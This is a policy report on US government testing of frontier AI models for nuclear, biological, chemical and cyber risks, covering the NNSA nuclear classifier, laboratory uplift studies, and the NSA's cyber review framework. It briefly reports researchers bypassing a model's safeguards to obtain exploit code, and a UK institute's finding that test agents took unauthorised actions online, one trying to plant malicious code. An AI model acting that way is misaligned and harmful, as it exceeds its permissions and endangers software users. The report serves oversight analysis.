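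There is therefore no public evidence on whether either model produced anything that worried NNSA. The agency later helped Anthropic build a filter for nuclear conversations, which suggests it saw some risk. But it might have wanted a filter even if it saw no risk in these models, since the next model could give better-informed answers.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025. It is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic described how the two sides built it:

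1. NNSA drew on a year of red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development and not nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
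4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts let NNSA and Anthropic check the work without NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic handing over its users' conversations.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first reported the 5.2% as the share of benign conversations flagged, but later corrected the error.

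The classifier labeled 96.2% of the conversations correctly. The other 3.8% were all harmful conversations that it missed. These made up 5.2% of the harmful conversations, so about 73% of the test set was harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of artificial prompts at more than 300. If the published test used about 300, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about 11.

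Eighty benign conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80. Real users' conversations are also overwhelmingly harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. If one in 10,000 nuclear conversations is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then in a million conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

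Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave enough context to show that they were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers. The test was fair because they did not know the classifier was running, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and a more careful user might be harder to catch. Anthropic did not publish error rates from real use.

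Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. According to the institute's summary of her argument, a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

Anthropic presumably did not train Claude on classified documents. But a model might piece secrets together from public sources, as the government believed Howard Morland had done in the *Progressive* case. NNSA's red-team results could help show whether Claude can do this, but they are secret. The classifier could be useful even if Claude knows little, because it can flag a user who is trying to build a weapon.

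The project's future became uncertain in early 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology over six months after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Energy does not appear to have announced the outcome. Anthropic could keep running the classifier by itself, but it would need NNSA's help to update the list of warning signs as weapons specialists learned more.

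### Laboratory biology at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of NNSA's three weapons design laboratories, announced a biology project with OpenAI in July 2024. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 on written tasks but wanted to go further, because writing the steps of an experiment is much easier than carrying them out with real samples. Its newer model, GPT-4o, could also take voice and images, so a beginner could show it the equipment through a camera and ask for help.

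The project used harmless tasks that require ordinary laboratory skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in its 2024 release that experts would carry out a safe procedure and deal with problems along the way. The team would then measure how much GPT-4o improved the experts' accuracy and the number of tasks they completed.

A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described a study of people without that expertise. They followed an AI model's guidance to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, then purified the insulin. The laboratory concluded that AI could improve beginners' ability to do complex experiments, for good or harmful purposes, but it did not say by how much.

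OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos designed the experiment and supplied the technical expertise. The technical paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), lists Los Alamos's internal research program as the main source of funding. The Energy–Commerce memorandum of understanding (MOU) of August 2024 provided no money for testing, and Los Alamos could do the study partly because it had its own research budget.

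A larger randomised trial, not known to involve the Energy Department, gives some reason for caution about the laboratory's conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how novices attempted complex laboratory tasks with or without access to language models. Access brought no substantial improvement, and participants who used the models more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

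The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since a model can help with some steps without making a beginner much more likely to finish a long project. The Los Alamos study gave clearer evidence of how AI might help than of how much it helps. Models have also improved considerably since mid-2025, so neither study can show what today's models would do for a novice.

### AI security research at Oak Ridge

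The Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee looks for ways attackers could make AI systems fail, including systems that protect critical infrastructure.

CAISER's staff use a tool called Lantern to evaluate such attacks and were preparing a second, Photon, to assess large numbers of models. CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that a manual assessment takes months, while an agency may want to start using a system within a month. Oak Ridge therefore wants to run the assessments on its high-performance computers.

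Begoli's team was working with the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to spread the tools across government. This work fits the Energy Department's responsibility for the power grid.

### What companies test for themselves

AI companies now do their own extensive testing for chemical and biological risks. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests by company staff and outside experts, including a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte.

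One exercise paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. The graders estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

For chemical weapons, Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. The model helped significantly, but testers also found arithmetic errors and overly optimistic plans. Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applied matching safeguards.

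These exercises mainly tested planning and advice, whereas Los Alamos watched people work at a laboratory bench. The card also has no separate section on nuclear weapons, which fits the legal position that companies need the government's help to test for nuclear secrets. NNSA may still have done testing, since any results could be classified.

### Whether the tests went through Commerce

The 2024 MOU made Commerce the lead negotiator for access to companies' models but let each department make its own arrangements, as Energy and its laboratories seem to have done.

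| Project | Who arranged it | Known role of the other department |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear red-teaming, from April 2024 | NNSA and Anthropic | None for Commerce |
| Biology study, announced July 2024 | Los Alamos and OpenAI | None for Commerce |
| Nuclear classifier, announced August 2025 | NNSA, Energy's laboratories and Anthropic | None for Commerce |
| Lantern and Photon | Oak Ridge, with other agencies | None for Commerce |
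| DualChem chemistry benchmark, published October 2026 | The Center and Scale AI | None for Energy |

Both company partnerships began before the MOU. The classifier came a year after it, but Anthropic still credited only NNSA and Energy's laboratories. Anthropic hoped other developers would build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA" and planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. OpenAI likewise listed the Center and Los Alamos separately when it described its partners in biology.

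Direct deals let NNSA discuss nuclear risks with a company without involving Commerce staff who may lack the necessary clearance, and they let Los Alamos plan an experiment with the people who built the model. But people outside Energy may not know what its laboratories have already tested. A developer without contacts at a weapons laboratory may also find it harder to get the same help. Having a single negotiator at Commerce was meant to make that easier.

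Other tests may have gone through the Center. The Energy Department belongs to the interagency taskforce that the Center chairs, but NIST has not said which evaluations Energy's specialists joined. From October 2024 to June 2026, a presidential memorandum required NNSA to send the Center its test results, as far as secrecy rules allowed, but there is no public record of whether it did.

### DualChem and the chemical overlap

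Both departments can run unclassified chemical tests under the MOU, but the clearest public example came from Commerce. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, asked the government which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale published the result, DualChem, on 28 October 2026 under a research agreement with the Center dating from February 2025.

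DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis methods. According to FedScoop, experts selected the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are realistic ones that a chemist might ask for legitimate or harmful purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often rated the severity of a question's risks differently from experts. Even when a model identified an answer as open to misuse, it usually answered anyway. Scale found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though it had expected one.

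The accuracy score alone does not measure how dangerous a model is, because a model could score well by being good at harmless chemistry, or score badly by refusing to answer despite having dangerous knowledge. Scale also wanted to study how much a model helps a beginner, but correct answers are only indirect evidence of that. An uplift study, like Anthropic's small one with chemists, would measure it more directly.

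Scale kept the questions private, so outsiders cannot judge their quality. Energy's chemists would be well placed to judge them and could compare the scores with results from classified tests, but FedScoop did not report any role for them. Energy also does not appear to have published a chemical benchmark of its own. For now, the two departments' public work in chemistry overlaps little because only one of them is publishing results.

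### The Genesis Mission

Most of the Energy Department's recent AI effort has gone into using AI for science. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to NIST. The White House science office leads the initiative, and the department is responsible for building and running its computing platform.

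The order calls this the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Researchers could use the data to train a model that suggests experiments, have robots carry some of them out, and use the results to improve the model.

The Energy Department's most valuable contribution may be its data. Its laboratories have decades of scientific records, many still unorganised, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. Congress had also given the department $150 million through 2026 to develop scientific AI models with industry.

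In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic said Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research, and cited the nuclear classifier as an example of their earlier work. Trump's instruction to stop working with Anthropic's technology came about two months later.

On 3 December 2026, Dille reported in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* that the Energy Department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working toward a broader network. Dille's source was Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science.

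The executive order requires Energy to follow the rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains, and to vet outside users before giving them access to data, models or computers. Outside partners must also comply with export controls. These security duties are meant to protect the platform from theft and misuse, but they do not require Energy to test whether its partners' models could help someone build a weapon.

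Such tests could become more important as the mission grows. Khlaaf's objection to the nuclear classifier depended on Claude never having seen nuclear secrets. Security rules should keep Restricted Data away from models that lack the right protection, but a model with access to decades of laboratory research could still combine unclassified findings in ways that no one had considered. NNSA's specialists would be the obvious people to test for that.

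Genesis also changes the Energy Department's relationship with the companies whose models it tests. Working with those models every day should help the laboratories understand them and may make it easier to arrange access for testing. But the department now depends on some of these companies for its largest science program, which could make it more reluctant to publish embarrassing test results.

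### The 2024 and 2026 memoranda

On 4 August 2026, NIST announced a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy's Office of Science to support the Genesis Mission. The memorandum differs from the 2024 agreement in nearly every important respect.

| | 2024 memorandum | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Energy's side | Under secretary for science and innovation, and NNSA | Office of Science |
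| Commerce's side | NIST, including the Center | NIST; the announcement does not mention the Center |
| Purpose | Testing AI models and making them safer | Using AI to speed up research and innovation |
| Main subjects | Nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber threats, among others | Biotechnology, quantum science and materials |
| Planned work | Red-teaming, shared testbeds, guidance and privacy research | Two NIST projects, on manufacturing and cyber defense |
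| Tests of models for dangerous abilities | Central | Not in the announcement |

NIST plans to run both two-year projects with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The first will use AI agents and robots to improve manufacturing, starting with civilian and military drones, and aims to increase production capacity tenfold in two years. In the second, NIST and MITRE will develop agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids, water treatment plants and hospitals, and repair the damage.

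The second project is closer to AI safety than the first, but it uses AI to defend networks rather than testing whether a company's model could attack them. It also takes NIST further into protecting the power grid, where Energy has more experience, and the announcement does not describe what Energy's laboratories will contribute.

NIST and the Office of Science are still discussing further areas of work, so they could add model testing later. To test models for nuclear risks, they would also need NNSA, because the Office of Science does not run the weapons laboratories.

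## May to August 2026: cyber testing goes to the National Security Agency

At the start of June 2026, the US government's main contact for companies that wanted a model tested was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Center had just reached agreements with three more developers. Within a week, President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the central decision about models' hacking abilities. He also rescinded NSM-25, the 2024 presidential memorandum that had set out the Center's role in government testing.

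### Three more companies

The Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, so the Center now had agreements with five leading developers. NIST said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements let the Center test models before and after release and do research with the companies.

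Developers often give the Center a version of their model with weaker safeguards or none. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer. Without the safeguards, they can directly measure the skill that someone who stole the model could use. But this test doesn't show how well the product would resist an ordinary user with bad intentions, so testers also need the version the company plans to sell.

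The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which could fill a gap in the memorandum of understanding (MOU) that Energy and Commerce signed in August 2024. But NIST did not explain how a company's model would get onto a secure computer or which agency would receive it.

Commerce had rivals for this work. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Late that month the Center and the NSA had access to the model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), but CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, did not.

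The day before the Center's announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported discussions of a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Later in May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and Commerce disagreed over who should evaluate models. The administration seemed to prefer the spy agencies.

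Some Democrats also wanted the NSA involved. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut called it the home of the government's "real computational brains" and said it would be "insane" not to give it the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). Himes was arguing for access, and the NSA already had access to Mythos Preview. Trump also gave the agency's director a decision to make.

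### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after weeks of delay. Most of it concerns defending computer networks. Section 3 covers new AI models, and officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to carry it out.

They had to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to covered models. The White House published the full text, which assigns the roles as follows.

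| Official or department | Designing the benchmark, threshold and framework | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, through the NSA director | Shares responsibility | The NSA director decides |
| Homeland Security, through CISA's director | Shares responsibility | Consulted |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility | No role |
| White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director | Consulted | The National Cyber Director is consulted |
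| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST's director | Consulted | No role |
| Energy | Not named | Not named |

Treasury is a surprising choice to design a hacking test, but it has long worked with banks on their security. Trump also put it in charge of a new clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws by AI companies and infrastructure operators.

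Commerce now has a much smaller role. In 2024 President Biden told the NSA to coordinate its classified cyber tests with the Center. Now the benchmark's designers must consult NIST's director, but the NSA director can decide that a particular model is covered without asking anyone at Commerce. The order does not mention the Center.

The order does not mention the Department of Energy, even though Energy's laboratories study attacks on the power grid. The designers could still involve the department, because they must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate".

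The extent of the NSA director's power is ambiguous. After telling the three departments to "determine the threshold", Trump added that the NSA director would make "such a determination". Read literally, this lets the director set the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy institute, instead takes it to mean that the departments set the threshold and the director then decides which models exceed it. The second reading makes more sense of the paragraph, since there would be little point in giving three departments a task and then handing it to one of them in the next sentence.

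The framework was to let a developer ask whether a model under development was covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer would also be able to help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described them as ending at public release, which can come later. Suppose the invented company Brackwater wants to give a model to some banks and power companies on 1 October and sell it to everyone on 1 November. The government would get access on 1 September at the earliest, two months before the public release. Brackwater could offer the government only a week, because 30 days is a maximum.

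Trump ruled out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or approval process for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, so it did not stop Commerce from using export controls, which have their own statute, against two Anthropic models later in June.

The NSA may still put a company's model on its list if the company declines to take part. The order does not require the developer's consent for a designation, and once a model is on sale, the NSA could test it as any other customer could. The designation would then have few direct consequences under section 3, though customers and other agencies might treat it as a warning.

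The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order would not apply to a model that was poor at breaking into computers, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or reveal dangerous information about warheads. Responsibility for testing for those dangers did not change for at least three more days.

The White House described the order as narrow, posting that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but was concerned that the order is vague about how models are chosen. The Congressional Research Service pointed to possible gaps if major developers declined to participate, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make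 those systems a target.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argued that the president should have ordered a public evaluation standard, because the Center already had agreements with companies and was testing their models. Public reporting by the Center was also becoming less likely. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had told the Center to stop publishing its findings.

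### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented it as a way to get the best AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum mainly concerns how the government uses AI, but it replaced all of NSM-25, including the part that divided up testing of what companies' models could do in the wrong hands.

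NSPM-11 does not mention Commerce or NIST at all. Energy has several tasks.

| Task | Who works with Energy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for secure computing, including a range for testing AI in national security uses | The president's science adviser and budget director lead, with Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 September 2026 |
| Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
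| Exchanges of data and models among national security agencies | Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| Joint strategy for managing AI risks in national security agencies | Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence lead; Homeland Security and Treasury also help | 3 October 2026 |
| AI for national security through the Genesis Mission | "Relevant agencies" and private companies | None |

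The company partnerships come closest to the testing that Energy did under Biden. They may include joint red-team exercises, help vetting staff, shared threat intelligence, and better data center security. One aim is to prevent "malicious distillation", in which a rival cheaply copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on large numbers of that model's answers. The red-teaming could include a search for nuclear secrets, but its stated purpose is to protect American models from attackers.

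Energy, Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence therefore each have instructions to form partnerships with AI companies. They must coordinate their contacts only "when practicable", according to the text the White House published. Commerce has no part in these partnerships, although Lutnick had made the Center the government's primary contact for industry. A developer could easily receive similar requests from several agencies.

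Trump also gave the security agencies work that resembles NIST's. The NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review the methods before any publication. NIST has more experience writing test methods for others to follow, and the security agencies can ask for its help.

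The memorandum could also affect Energy's existing work with companies. Agencies responsible for national security systems must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Those policies include ensuring that no company can disable or restrict a system the armed forces depend on. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for certain reasons, including testing. If Energy's review of its Anthropic contracts goes against the company, a waiver might let the nuclear weapons laboratories keep testing Claude.

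### What the 2024 assignments rest on now

Most of the deadlines in Biden's NSM-25 had passed by the time Trump rescinded it, so this mainly affected continuing duties. The table shows the public basis for each of these duties since June 2026.

| Assignment in NSM-25 | Public basis since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Center is the main contact for AI developers | Lutnick's statement of June 2025; the Energy–Commerce MOU |
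| The Center leads voluntary, unclassified tests before release | Lutnick's statement, the AI Action Plan, the MOU and the company agreements |
| The Center tests models' ability to act on their own | The MOU |
| The NSA runs classified cyber tests | Executive Order 14409 |
| Energy tests for nuclear and radiological risks | The MOU, and Energy's general responsibility for nuclear weapons secrets |
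| Energy finishes initial nuclear tests within 30 days of receiving a model | None |
| Energy develops classified chemical and biological tests | The MOU, without the joint plan that Biden required |
| Agencies send the Center their test results within 30 days | None; the MOU has Energy and Commerce share results "as appropriate" |
| The Center and Energy report to the president every year | None |

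The NSA is the only agency in the table whose main testing task is still backed by a presidential order. Trump signed that order three days before he rescinded NSM-25, so the NSA's cyber work continued without a break.

Energy is still the agency best equipped to test AI models for nuclear risks, but the only public basis for its lead is now the non-binding MOU. If Commerce withdrew, Energy would lose the Center's promise to negotiate access to models on its behalf. That would matter less for laboratories that already deal with companies directly.

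The Center lost more, because although Lutnick can instruct it to keep working, a commerce secretary cannot order the NSA or the Department of Energy to send it anything. Testing for autonomy is in the weakest position, since Lutnick left it off his list in 2025 and the MOU is the only remaining document that clearly assigns it. NIST's staff can continue such tests if their managers want them.

A classified annex to NSPM-11 could contradict this account. Trump called for the annex within 90 days, by 3 September, to deal with "sensitive national security issues". Nuclear and biological tests would fit that description. The annex may restore Energy's duties, with deadlines, or give them to another agency. It is unclear whether the White House finished it on time. Whatever the annex contains, a developer without cleared staff would struggle to rely on it when deciding which agency to call.

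### The framework finished in August

The National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that officials had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

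The next day the White House discussed it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. What the public knows of the contents comes mostly from people familiar with that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described these reported terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
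- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration will do the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access.

Reviewers who test nearly finished models see something close to what customers will get, but a company that has already scheduled its launch has little time to fix a serious problem. The Center's agreements, with their stripped-down models, suit earlier testing better. A company could do both, but nothing public indicates how the two sets of tests fit together or whether the NSA and the Center would exchange results.

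The limit on employees' access could be important because companies often use a new model internally for weeks before selling it, and most proposals for government testing have ignored that period. If Nolan's account is right, the framework would reduce internal use for up to 30 days. This would also hurt the company, since its engineers would temporarily lose their best tool.

The White House told developers on 4 August that it would not include open-weight models. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted US open models to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that conventional regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and called for a "flexible, adaptable structure".

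Chinese open-weight developers would probably not have submitted their models anyway. Excluding American open-weight models is harder to justify. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can switch it off or add a filter, but it cannot recall an open one. If the government is going to test any models before release, it has more reason to test open ones. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, but some open-model developers dislike it because customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

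### The fight over publication

Trump's order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official defended keeping the framework private, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini.

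In September more than two dozen groups asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor. The free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued for the group that the process had no legal authority "of any kind" and that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products. The first claim is hard to defend if the programme is truly voluntary, because agencies do not need a special law to examine something a company offers them. It becomes stronger if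 a company has reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

The government sent the group 132 pages in mid-September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", as the AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, put it. Protect Democracy and the government then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused that as well. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and supplied only an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index:

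- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release

The government cited the exemption for classified national security information, among others, when it withheld the framework. That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only parts of it.

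The emails suggest that officials had treated at least one model as covered and were approving partners for it by late June, five weeks before the framework was finished. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said only that the agency was having many conversations with companies, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) found no proof that developers were yet providing models through the programme. The index shows that at least partner selection was under way. One of the 28 records is a letter from Commerce, so that department still had some role in approving partners.

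### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director can both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so no expert outside the process can catch a mistake. IAPS reads the order as having the NSA set the standard jointly with Treasury and CISA, but both would probably defer to the NSA because it knows the most about hacking.

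The NSA's double role is mainly a problem because of the secrecy around it. Combining the two jobs is common in government. The Federal Aviation Administration writes safety rules for aircraft and certifies that aircraft meet them, but its rules are public, and a manufacturer can challenge a decision in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA cannot see the full standard without permission, and Trump's order gives the developer no right it could enforce.

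There is a good case for some of that secrecy. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and realistic questions might reveal unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses against other countries. Publishing the exact threshold would let a company stop just below it and would show foreign governments which abilities Washington considers dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, which covers how a company submits a model, who sees it, how long each step takes and how a company can dispute the result. Seven published pages on those subjects, with a few lines blacked out if necessary, would reveal very little to a hacker.

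The NSA's expertise is also a strong argument for its involvement. The Center relied on NSA specialists when it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But expertise does not prevent ordinary errors, such as the wrong score in NIST's public summary of those tests. Any reader could find that error by comparing the summary with the technical report. A similar error in a classified benchmark might affect whether a model was covered, and only a few people could notice it.

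Testers can also make more serious mistakes. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. Because the institute published this, other testers could check their own setups for the same weakness. The NSA might privately warn other agencies about such an accident, but companies and foreign institutes would be less likely to hear of it.

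The NSA also wants to use these models itself, which Liu's objection does not cover. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, both to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This interest may make the NSA an excellent judge of a model's hacking ability, but it may also make the agency slower to recommend fixing a flaw that it could exploit.

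Trump anticipated part of this problem by requiring the framework to limit how the government may use the models it receives. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those limits bar the NSA from using an unreleased model in an operation.

According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan wants to put oversight in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Liu proposes a smaller change that would leave the final decision with cleared federal agencies. The Defense Department would designate independent assessors from research centers the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers have secure facilities and cyber specialists, and they do not depend on AI companies for money.

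However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Energy's contractor-run laboratories belong to the same legal category of research center but get most of their money from a different department, so they would have less reason to agree with the NSA. They also have classified computers, though they work with AI companies on the Genesis Mission. Using them would bring Energy into a process that Trump's order left it out of.

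Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would be easier to do. The government withheld the partners' names partly because they came from companies' confidential customer lists, but it could publish the criteria without naming any customers. A rural hospital or small power company could then find out whether it qualified for early access, which it currently has no public way to do.

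## June and July 2026: Commerce blocks models with export controls

Executive Order 14409 put the National Security Agency in charge of judging models' hacking abilities but gave no agency the power to block a model. Ten days after President Trump signed it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to block two models. The Commerce Department includes both the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests US companies' unreleased models only if the companies agree.

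### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners, on 9 June 2026. Only Fable's extra safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic had given the government a preview, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and US and British government testers had helped red-team the safeguards.

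Amazon researchers then found a way around some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's account that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

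Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). The members asked who had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada,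 sued to overturn the order.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of government-approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained blocked, so Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model had been available for three days and offline for about two and a half weeks.

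### How an export rule can withdraw a product at home

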